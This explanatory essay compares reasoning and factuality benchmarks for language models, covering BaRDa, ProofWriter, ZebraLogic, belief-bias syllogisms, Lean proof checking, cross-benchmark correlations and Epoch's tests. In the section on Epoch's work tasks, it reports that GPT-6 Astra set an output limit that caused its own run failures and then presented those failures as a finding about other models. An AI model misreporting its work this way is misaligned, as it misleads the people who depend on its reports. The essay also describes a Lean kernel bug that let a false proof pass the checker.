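Suppose a model reads that Rex is an animal and that living things need water, and has to decide whether Rex needs water. An entailment test rewards the model for supplying the missing fact that animals are living things, but a deduction test penalises it for doing so. The right answer depends on the convention the test's makers chose. The last two conventions in the table come from *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), a deduction test by the three researchers who later made BaRDa.

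| Convention | "Rex needs water" |
|---|---|
| Textual entailment, as in BaRDa | Follows |
| Deduction, open world (what nobody can prove or disprove is unknown) | Unknown |
| Deduction, closed world (what nobody can prove is false) | False |

A model that answers "yes" here may understand the logic but have misjudged which convention applies. A habit that raises scores on BaRDa can therefore lower them on deduction benchmarks.

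The habit has a good defence. Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues argue in *BoardgameQA* (2023) that tests which supply all the necessary knowledge don't reflect real problems, where people constantly rely on unstated knowledge. If a rule applies to anyone in Canada and the dog is in Montreal, no sensible reader needs a premise saying that Montreal is in Canada. They also point out that a program could score highly on fully specified problems by translating them into logic and using a solver, but that score would be little evidence of how well it would do in practice.

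Everyday rules also have exceptions, which strict logic handles badly. Kazemi and colleagues give the example of Tweety, a penguin. Penguins are birds, birds fly, and penguins do not fly. If these rules have no exceptions, they imply that Tweety both flies and doesn't fly, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. People apply the more specific rule and conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. Many of BaRDa's science statements are generalisations with exceptions like these, so strict validity isn't obviously the better standard for them.

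But this defence of filling gaps in general doesn't justify every premise a model adds. The inference "whales live in the sea and fish breathe with gills, so whales breathe with gills" has the same form as the animals inference, and both stated premises are true, but it relies on the false premise that whales are fish. Readers can't tell from a bare "yes" what the model added, and in a contract or a mathematical proof, an unstated premise may be what is in dispute.

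One of ProofWriter's tasks tests the two abilities separately. The model gets a set of statements and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, and has to name a single missing fact, other than the conclusion itself, that would make it follow. For the question about Rex, a correct answer would be that Rex is a living thing.

### Tests built from rules

BaRDa's gold labels come largely from votes. A deduction test can calculate them. For ProofWriter, a program generated random facts and rules in a formal language, worked out everything that follows, and turned the results into English with templates. One problem includes these statements:

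- Charlie is blue, and Charlie is big.
- If someone is blue then they are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet.

The proof that Charlie is quiet has a depth of three: blue implies kind, kind implies young, and big and young together imply quiet. The test's designers can choose the depth, and nobody can look up the answer in an encyclopedia.

Tafjord and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model to give both an answer and a proof. As proof depth rose from zero to five, its answers stayed between 98.5% and 100% correct, but the share of correct proofs fell from 99.6% to 86.4%. At depth five, at least 13% of the questions had a right answer with a faulty proof, though a proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched a known correct one. The decline is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. If every level had the 98.7% success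 rate of depth one, about 94% of the proofs at depth five would be correct. However, deep proofs can branch, so they may contain more steps than their depth suggests.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) instead tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which had not been trained for the task, on a dataset called PrOntoQA. Its problems need only one rule of inference, which derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". The premises can be true, deliberately false or about invented categories. The English is simple enough that a program can translate each step a model writes into logic and check it.

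Most individual steps were valid, even with invented categories. The models were worse at choosing which valid step to take. Suppose the task is to show that Fae is not herbivorous. Once a model has shown that Fae is a carnivore, it can use the rule that carnivores are not herbivorous, or the rule that carnivores are mammals. The second step is just as valid, but it leads toward vertebrates and animals instead of the goal. This weakness can't be measured with BaRDa's single-step inferences, because a model never has to choose the next step.

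Saparov and He also checked how well answer accuracy matched proof accuracy. The two matched fairly well if a proof could skip obvious steps, but poorly if it had to include every step. Whether right answers came with sound reasoning therefore depended partly on how much of its reasoning the model was expected to write out.

Template sentences about Charlie and Fae are monotonous. *FOLIO* (Han and colleagues, 2022) instead uses problems that experts wrote in more natural English. According to *FOL2NS* (2026), the dataset has 1,430 examples drawn from 487 short "stories", with a vocabulary of 4,351 words and a logical formula for each sentence. A program can use the formulas to check the labels. With more natural English, however, most of the stories fit the real world, and Saparov and He object that a model might recall an answer instead of deducing it. Han and colleagues also can't adjust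 the difficulty automatically, as they could with generated problems.

### Puzzles that require search

In the logic puzzles of Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, a model has to work out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Peter Clark of the BaRDa team is one of the researchers. Their example has three houses in a row. Eric, Peter and Arnold live there, one in each. They drink milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

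1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Clue 4 puts a neighbour on the milk drinker's left, so he can't be in the first house. Clue 6 rules out the second house, so Eric is in the third and the cook is in the second. Arnold can't be in the first house, so he is the cook. That leaves Peter in the first house, with the tea and the gardening, and Eric as the photographer.

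To make a puzzle, a program starts from a random solution and lists all the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, using a solver to make sure only one solution remains. The label is therefore certain, whereas people disagreed about BaRDa's inferences.

The number of possible arrangements measures the difficulty. With $N$ houses and $M$ attributes, there are

$$(N!)^M$$

The example has $(3!)^3 = 216$ possible arrangements. The largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$. This count is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because good clues can lead straight to the answer even when there are a huge number of arrangements. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted how often a standard solver ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack.

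The table shows the share of puzzles that four models solved completely, by number of arrangements.

| | Under 1,000 (%) | 1,000 to a million (%) | A million to 10 billion (%) | 10 billion or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-4o appears to reason competently in the first column and very poorly in the last. Testing it only on small puzzles would not have revealed this failure, and BaRDa's inferences are even simpler than those puzzles.

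Lin and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 had inherent limits, but their own results suggest that those limits could be raised considerably. On the large puzzles, o1 and R1, which reason at length before answering, did far better than models that don't. The comparison somewhat favours o1, since the researchers ran it three times and kept the best result. Even with 405 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 solved none of the largest puzzles. The preview version of o1 wrote about ten times as much text per puzzle as GPT-4o. The results are now nearly two years old, so the last column is no guide to what the best models can do.

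With 128 tries per puzzle, GPT-4o found the right solution at least once for 69.1% of the puzzles, compared with 31.7% on a single try. A majority vote among the tries raised the score only to about 38%. GPT-4o could often produce the right solution without being able to pick it out, which a simple program could have done by checking each attempt against the clues.

### Valid inferences with unbelievable conclusions

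BaRDa's results suggested a content effect in GPT-4. Syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises about categories, allow a cleaner test of it.

Psychologists had described this bias in people by 1983. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found it in language models, which often accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reasoned less well about situations that contradicted real-world knowledge. PrOntoQA showed a related effect the same year, with models much less likely to take a wrong turn in a proof when its categories matched the real world.

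*BIS Reasoning 1.0* consists of 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that are all valid and all have unbelievable conclusions. In one, the premises are that all charcoal is processed biomass fuel and that all ceramics are charcoal, and the conclusion is that all ceramics are processed biomass fuel. The table compares the scores with those on NeuBAROCO, an older collection from which the researchers took a little over 300 syllogisms that conflict with common beliefs.

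| | BIS (%) | NeuBAROCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.7 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 99.6 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2 | 61.1 |

Newer models do very well here, so the paper's results don't fit its conclusion that belief bias remains a fundamental limitation of all kinds of models. But even a score of 99% on BIS doesn't show that a model can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones, because every inference in the set is valid and a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The test can still show that a model rejects valid arguments because their conclusions are absurd, as Claude 3 Opus apparently did.

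GPT-4o trailed GPT-5-mini by 20 points on BIS but led it by 2 points on NeuBAROCO, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The large gap on BIS may therefore partly reflect how readily each model answered yes. Believability had little effect on the strongest of the 14 models compared in 2025, which is better evidence that the bias has weakened.

Time to reason helps explain some of the scores. GPT-5-nano gained nearly 30 points on BIS when it could reason for longer, while Qwen3-32B did equally well with and without thinking. The wording of the prompt also mattered. The researchers retested GPT-4o on 100 syllogisms it had got wrong, using different prompts. It got 87 right when told to reason step by step, 76 when told to focus on logic and warned about unbelievable content, and 5 with the original wording.

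The model got 65 right when the question was worded politely but added no advice about reasoning. It is hard to attribute this to better logic. Politeness might have prompted more careful thought, as the researchers suggest, or it might have made the model more inclined to agree, which is always correct on this test.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians also skip steps in their proofs and trust the reader to fill them in. A proof checker doesn't allow this. Lean, the best-known one in recent AI research, is a programming language in which a person or a model writes out both a statement and its proof. A small core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules. In Lean, the repaired version of the animals inference looks like this:

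```lean
example (U : Type) (A B L W : U → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ x, A x → B x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, L x → W x)
    (h3 : ∀ x, A x → L x) :
    ∀ x, A x → W x :=
  fun x hx => h2 x (h3 x hx)
```

The last line is the proof. It takes any animal, uses the third premise to show that the animal is a living thing, and then uses the second to show that the animal needs water. Without `h3`, the kernel would reject this proof, and the countermodel rules out any other.

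Closing every gap can take a lot of work. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. One well-known proof about randomised algorithms requires that $n^k 2^{-n} < 1$, where $n$ is the length of the input. This holds for long inputs, but for $k = 2$ it fails when $n$ is 2, 3 or 4, so the formal proof has to treat short inputs separately. The proof also requires that a computer can quickly carry out some simple operations on strings of bits. Fortnow had left this out of his own account of the proof because he thought it was obvious, but it is very complicated to formalise.

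Even so, AI systems now produce checked proofs of major results. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which complexity theorists had relied on since 1999. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which can be described using a set of switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether all the conditions can hold at once. Like the house puzzles, this is a search for an arrangement that fits every clue.

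With $n$ switches there are $2^n$ arrangements. The hypothesis was that for some constant $c > 0$, every method that solves 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves a problem with $m$ conditions in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, so no such constant exists, but this happens extremely slowly. Ignoring the unstated constants, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is still about 0.97 for a million switches (logarithms to base 2). The result overturns a belief about what is possible in principle, but it doesn't make large puzzles easy to solve.

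This refutation followed OpenAI's release earlier that month of 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, some with Lean proofs. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow notes that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. These were open research problems, so the low rate is no sign of weakness, but it matters when comparing such results with a benchmark score. A checker can discard any number of failed attempts, much as a program could have picked out GPT-4o's correct house puzzles, so checked proofs show that a system can reach a valid argument but not how often its first attempt is valid.

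### What the checker leaves to people

A checker certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file, but people still have to make sure that it is the statement they care about. For the exponential-time result, the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Someone had to read both to know that the weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

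The mismatch between a formal statement and its intended meaning can be much worse. The guide *Did you prove it?*, from the Lean community, warns that someone can easily write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Users can even redefine the ordinary numbers so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. If Lean's mathematical library doesn't already contain the statement, the guide calls for an expert to confirm the translation.

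People also need to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and add their own axioms, including false ones. A command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says a finished proof should normally depend on only three standard ones. For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, it recommends a stricter procedure in which a trusted person writes the statement separately and several independently written kernels check the proof against that statement.

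The kernel can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a fault in the kernel, according to an extract from the developers' report that the user skybrian posted as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and the developers released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the fault could defeat even the stricter procedure. One of the independent kernels didn't have this fault, but it had a different bug, and a single proof could exploit both.

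Such cases are a reason to use several checkers, not to distrust checked proofs in general. The exponential-time refutation also has support that doesn't depend on Lean. Anthropic published its own proof, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler ones within days.

A proof can have a certificate and still be hard to understand. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (China Science Daily) that Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, found the first version OpenAI sent him unreadable. He and other experts produced a clearer version before the release, and they plan a fully readable proof and two review meetings.

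Choosing the right formal statement is hard even for a sentence as simple as "animals need water to live". The translation at the start of this section treated "living thing" as a kind of object. Someone else might take it to mean a thing that is alive at the moment, and take "needs water to live" to mean that it has water whenever it is alive. With $V(x)$ for "x is alive" and $D(x)$ for "x has water", the second premise and the conclusion become

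$$\forall x\,(V(x) \to D(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\,\big((A(x) \land V(x)) \to D(x)\big)$$

where $\land$ means "and". Now the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, with nothing missing. Lean would accept a proof of this version and reject any proof of the first, and it has no way to tell which of them the English sentence means.

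## Whether a score in one class predicts scores in the others

BaRDa and the tests of the classes it omits differ in much more than subject. The table compares the main ones.

| Test | What the model has to do | Answer format | Source of the labels | Score from guessing | What makes items hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRDa, statements | Judge whether a science statement is true | Yes or no | Crowdworkers' votes and exam answers | 50%, or 74% by always saying yes | Vague wording |
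| BaRDa, inferences | Judge whether a conclusion reasonably follows | Yes or no | Mostly crowdworkers' votes | 50%, or 60% by always saying yes | True sentences that don't support the conclusion |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall a name, date or number | Short open answer | Published sources | Near 0 | Obscure facts that earlier models got wrong |
| WikiProfile | Complete, recall or recognise a fact | Open answer or four options | Wikipedia | Near 0, or 25% with options | Rare subjects and reversed questions |
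| FActScore | Write a biography | Free text | Wikipedia, claim by claim | None defined | Little-known people |
| MontageLie | Score accurate summaries above misleading ones | A score for each summary | The known order of events | 50 | Small changes of order |
| GSM-Symbolic | Solve a school word problem | A number | Calculation from a template | Near 0 | Extra conditions and irrelevant remarks |
| Uncertain NLI | Estimate how likely a hypothesis is | 0 to 100% | Average of two or three people's ratings | A correlation of 0 | Small differences in likelihood |
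| Latent Coherence | Estimate several linked probabilities | Percentages | Bayes' rule | None defined | Sources of unstated reliability |
| ZebraLogic | Work out who lives in which house | A complete arrangement | A solver | Near 0 | The number of arrangements to search |

All of these tests give the model a self-contained text task that somebody else chose. They differ most in whether the model accepts or rejects an answer or produces one, and this affects what a percentage means. A program that always says yes scores 60% on BaRDa's inferences, whereas scoring 60% on SimpleQA Verified requires a lot of stored facts.

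Rescaling can correct for guessing, so that the guessing score becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100:

$$\text{rescaled score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{guessing score}}{100 - \text{guessing score}}$$

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, GPT-4's 79.2% on BaRDa's inferences becomes 58 if guessing means tossing a coin, and 49 if it means always saying yes. But this rescaling doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Haas and colleagues picked questions for SimpleQA Verified that earlier models had missed, while Clark and colleagues kept BaRDa items on which people agreed. A model that scores 80% on BaRDa and 40% on SimpleQA Verified therefore isn't necessarily better at science than at dates.

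It makes more sense to ask whether the models that do best on one test also do best on another. BaRDa's results can't answer this, because Clark and colleagues tested only four models.

### When scores rise together

If the models that are best at judging science statements were also best at recall, arithmetic and logic puzzles, a developer could run an inexpensive yes/no test and predict the other scores. This is the strongest argument for narrow tests, and evidence supports it because, in large collections of results, models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others.

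Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews three attempts to explain this pattern. Two of them use factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human test scores. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many tests. In the basic model,

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists one model's scores, and $f$ is the model's level on each factor. The loadings in $L$ measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The term $e$ covers whatever is specific to one test, such as odd formatting, wrong labels and luck.

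With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, would have a correlation of 0.72. Factor analysis estimates the loadings but doesn't identify the factor, which could be a general ability or just practice with multiple-choice questions.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to 29 models and 34 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they settled on three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. These factors did not match the usual division between facts and logic. The comprehension factor included general knowledge tests and two deduction tests, while school mathematics belonged to the reasoning factor. The statistical fit was poor by the usual standards, which the researchers had expected with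 so few models.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested 591 open models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between test scores. They had hoped to find separate factors for abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as quantitative knowledge and knowledge of particular subjects, but no acceptable statistical model separated these. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. This is the most favourable result for using one test in place of another.

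Ruan and colleagues (2024) were more interested in prediction. They reduced seven benchmark scores for 77 models to three numbers per model, using principal component analysis, a method similar to factor analysis but with no error term. The first number alone captured about 80% of the variation, and all three captured 96.7%. The researchers then assumed that the score on a new task rises along an S-shaped curve as these numbers increase:

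$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \cdot s)}}$$

Here $s$ stands for the model's three numbers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. These "observational scaling laws" predicted scores on complex tasks better than curves based on a model's size or the computation used to train it.

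High correlations also make it harder to say what a test measures. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics test, it may be a good predictor, but there is little reason to say it measures mathematical ability. Likewise, the better BaRDa's reasoning score predicted everything else, the weaker the evidence would be that it measures reasoning in particular.

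### What is left after removing model size

Kearns argues that scores on different benchmarks correlate because they all rise with a model's number of parameters, much as children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Among children of about the same age, shoe size barely predicts reading ability. By the same reasoning, among models with similar numbers of parameters, a score on one benchmark would barely predict scores on the others.

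Across 4,395 open models, the average correlation between scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, was 0.64. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The subtasks were all multiple choice and ranged from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. If scores are roughly normally distributed, then of two randomly chosen models, the one that does better on one subtask also does better on another about 73% of the time.

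Kearns then estimated how each subtask's score rises with size, subtracted that trend, and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48, which corresponds to 67% instead of 73%. A few pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between subtasks, but much of it remains.

Scale may still explain some of the remainder, because parameter count ignores the amount of training text, which can differ greatly between two models with 8 billion parameters. The sample also contains many related models. Ilić and Gignac cut their original 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns dropped only the 181 with incomplete results. Large families of near-copies may therefore strongly influence the averages.

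The thesis goes further and calls the dominant general factor "illusory", a stand-in for model size, but the results don't support so strong a claim. In a standard factor analysis of the 19 subtasks, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation, but size explained only 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained 25%.

Kearns also ran the analysis after converting the scores to fit S-shaped curves. The single large factor then split into two of similar importance, with 41% and 37% of the shared variation. Size did not cause this split, which appeared before Kearns added size to the analysis and hardly changed afterward (41% and 36%). The general factor therefore depended heavily on the assumption that scores rise in a straight line with ability.

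A prediction test better shows whether one score can stand in for another. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models on the missing subtask to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The table shows the average squared error on a transformed scale, so only the comparison between methods matters. The last column leaves out Temporal Sequences, a subtask so hard to predict that its errors dominate the averages.

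| Prediction from | All 19 subtasks | Without Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's factors, which include size | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The difference between Kearns's method and observational scaling laws is not statistically significant, and about two thirds of it comes from one subtask, Temporal Sequences. Both methods predicted scores far better than model size alone did. If the subtasks had nothing in common except that bigger models do better on them, knowing a model's other 18 scores would have barely improved on predictions from its parameter count. This result is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores help predict each other.

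However, the subtasks share a format that removes much of the difference between the tests in the first table. The model always has options to choose from, it can't decline to answer, and it never has to write a paragraph. Kearns acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended questions.

Even within this format, the correlations vary widely. Two subtasks that involve looking up attributes in a list had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was only 0.11 between Sports Understanding, where the model judges whether a sentence about a named athlete is plausible, and Web of Lies, where it works out who is telling the truth from a chain of accusations. At that level, if one of two models did better on the first subtask, it would also do better on the second about 54% of the time. Of the subtasks in the data, these two come closest to a test of encyclopedic facts and a test of deduction.

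That figure may exaggerate the separation between the two subtasks. Both have two options per question, and if most of these open models were close to guessing on Web of Lies, the differences between their scores there would be largely luck, which wouldn't correlate with scores on the other subtask.

### Choosing between two frontier models

A correlation across thousands of models of every size is of limited use to someone choosing between two of the best. If the scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, then for two models picked at random, the one that does better on one test does better on the other about 86% of the time. This seems to make a strong case for running only one test to compare a random pair, but the case is weaker for two of the best models, because their scores are usually closer together.

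Among frontier models alone, scores on the first test have a standard deviation of only 3 points. The trend is the same, but individual models still deviate from it by about 6.5 points, so the correlation falls to 0.38. The model that scores higher on the first test also scores higher on the second only 62% of the time. If two models are just 2 points apart on the first test, the figure is 58%.

The tests are the same throughout this example. The high correlation came mostly from comparing weak models with strong ones, and one test is enough to tell those apart.

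### Facts from memory and facts from a search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 recent models on four kinds of factual task. In one, a model answers short questions from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). In another, it uses a search engine to answer harder questions, such as in which month of 2017 European regulators granted a special status to a drug that the question identifies only by a database number.

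GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.7% and 73.2% with search, but 55.8% and 30.6% from memory. Their similar search scores would not have predicted the 25-point gap from memory.

The paper's detailed results rule out the explanation that Opus 4.5 declined to answer questions it could have answered correctly, as some Claude models did on SimpleQA Verified. These results differ from the paper's headline figures by 0.1 points in places.

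| | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From memory: right overall | 55.7 | 30.5 |
| From memory: declined | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| From memory: right when attempted | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| With search: right overall | 77.7 | 73.2 |
| With search: declined | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| With search: right when attempted | 85.5 | 88.2 |

When answering from memory, the two models declined almost equally often. Even if Opus 4.5 had known the answer to every question it declined, it would have scored only 44.5%, 11 points below GPT-5, so the gap comes from what the models could recall.

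Refusals affect the comparison much more when the models can search. Opus 4.5 was right slightly more often when it gave an answer, but it declined nearly twice as many questions as GPT-5. If it had attempted as many, it would have needed to get 58% of the extra questions right to catch up. That seems possible, though the questions a model declines are probably harder. So the 4.5-point gap may reflect only a difference in caution, while the 25-point gap reflects a difference in recall.

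Opus 4.5 scored 8 points higher with search than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, but no higher from memory. This shows that the ranking of models and the gaps between them can change when the task changes from recalling a fact to finding one. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much search helped either model on any particular question.

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the memory and search scores is only 0.23. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second from memory and thirteenth with search. This is probably partly because, when building the search test, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that the related Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and some that Gemini could answer with search. Without the two Gemini 2.5 models, the correlation rises to 0.47.

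With 15 models, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The results are therefore weak evidence of how closely the two abilities are correlated among leading models in general, and they don't conflict with Kearns's average of 0.64. But ranking these 15 models on one ability by their scores on the other would have put many of them in the wrong order.

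FACTS also tests whether a model's long answers stay faithful to a document in the prompt. These scores have a correlation of 0.28 with the memory scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory but 36.2% on faithfulness, while Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 62.1%. Their overall FACTS scores, which average all four tasks, are almost tied at 52.0 and 51.3, even though the two models differ by about 26 points on each of these tasks.

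### Index scores and real work

Averaging more benchmarks might give a better prediction. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into a single scale, so it works much like a general factor. It separates models of different generations well, but differences among the top models are small and depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

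Even the 2-point overall lead is uncertain. Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in an October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, so its score differed between the two pages by as much as the lead. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch changed its statistical method in November to get better-justified uncertainty estimates.

Epoch also tested whether models could do its own staff's work. The October round had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, so the index had predicted their relative performance well in this round.

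The tie doesn't prove that the two models are equally good at the work, because 11 tasks are too few to measure a difference precisely. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is about 13 points either way.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index. None met the employee standard, so even a top place on the index doesn't show that a model can do this work unaided.

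A good average over many kinds of work can also hide a weakness in one of them. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though the researchers considered it bad at software engineering.

The mistakes in Epoch's October round help explain why benchmark scores are an imperfect guide. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.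 Most benchmark questions are clearly defined, because otherwise they would be hard to grade.

Epoch's test also has a selection effect. The researchers removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing what models can already do keeps scores low, as it does in SimpleQA Verified, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models can do 65% of Epoch's work or are 65% of the way to automating it.

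### Detectors of false statements

Researchers can also look for a common ability inside a model. When a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A simple detector trained on these can often tell true statements from false ones, or a model's right answers from its wrong ones. If a detector trained on science statements also worked on dates, sums and inferences, the model would seem to represent truth in much the same way across all four.

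Most of the evidence suggests that a score in one class does not predict scores in the others. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to spot a model's own errors and found that they generally did not carry over to other datasets, though they worked better between tasks that require similar skills. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that simple detectors trained on different tasks had little in common.

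Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) got a more favourable result in *Truth is Universal*. A detector trained only on positive statements, such as "metal conducts electricity", can fail on negative ones, such as "metal does not conduct electricity". The paper found that part of the signal reverses when a statement contains "not", while another part tracks truth in both cases. A detector trained on both kinds of statement worked well on topics outside its training data.

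These results are compatible, because Bürger and colleagues mainly tested transfer from one set of short factual statements to another. A detector might work across all of BaRDa's science statements and still fail on arithmetic. The experiments used small open models and simple detectors, so a model could have a common representation of truth even if a detector fails to transfer. Still, a developer who has checked a detector only on short statements has little reason to trust it on calculations or long answers.

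## Which claims a narrow score can support

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.1% on BaRDa's statements and 79.2% on its inferences. A report could cite these scores for claims of very different strength. The table starts with the weakest.

| Claim about GPT-4 | Added assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It got these shares of BaRDa's items right | The gold labels are correct, and the scoring program read the replies correctly | A hand check of some labels and replies |
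| It would do about as well on similar items | The items fairly represent a larger pool, and GPT-4 had not seen them | Scores on new items made in the same way |
| It knows general science | The statements cover general science, and accepting a true sentence shows knowledge | Statements sampled from a whole curriculum, and open questions about the same facts |
| It reasons well | Short science inferences can stand for reasoning in general, and the right answers came from reasoning | Other subjects and kinds of inference, and the same arguments with different content |
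| It is truthful or honest | It gives the same answers when it has a reason to give others | Its answers to the same questions with and without pressure |

The method of setting out the assumptions behind a claim comes from educational testing. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as a property of an interpretation or use of a score, not of the test. On this view, nobody can call BaRDa valid or invalid without saying what they want to conclude from it. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists the four inferences in Kane's account: from a performance to a score, from the score to performance on the test's kind of task, from there to real-world performance, and from there to a decision.

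Kane writes that such a chain is "only as strong as its weakest link", and that strong evidence for one part doesn't make up for weakness in another. Reynolds's *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026) adds that the inferences must first connect to each other. Suppose one study shows that GPT-4 judges science inferences well, and another shows that people who reason well make good legal researchers. Both studies mention reasoning, but together they don't show that GPT-4 would be a good legal researcher, because they concern different abilities in different test-takers.

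The claims in the table don't all build on one another either. The claim about science depends on the factual score, the claim about reasoning depends on the reasoning score, and a model could satisfy both without being honest.

### From BaRDa's items to similar ones

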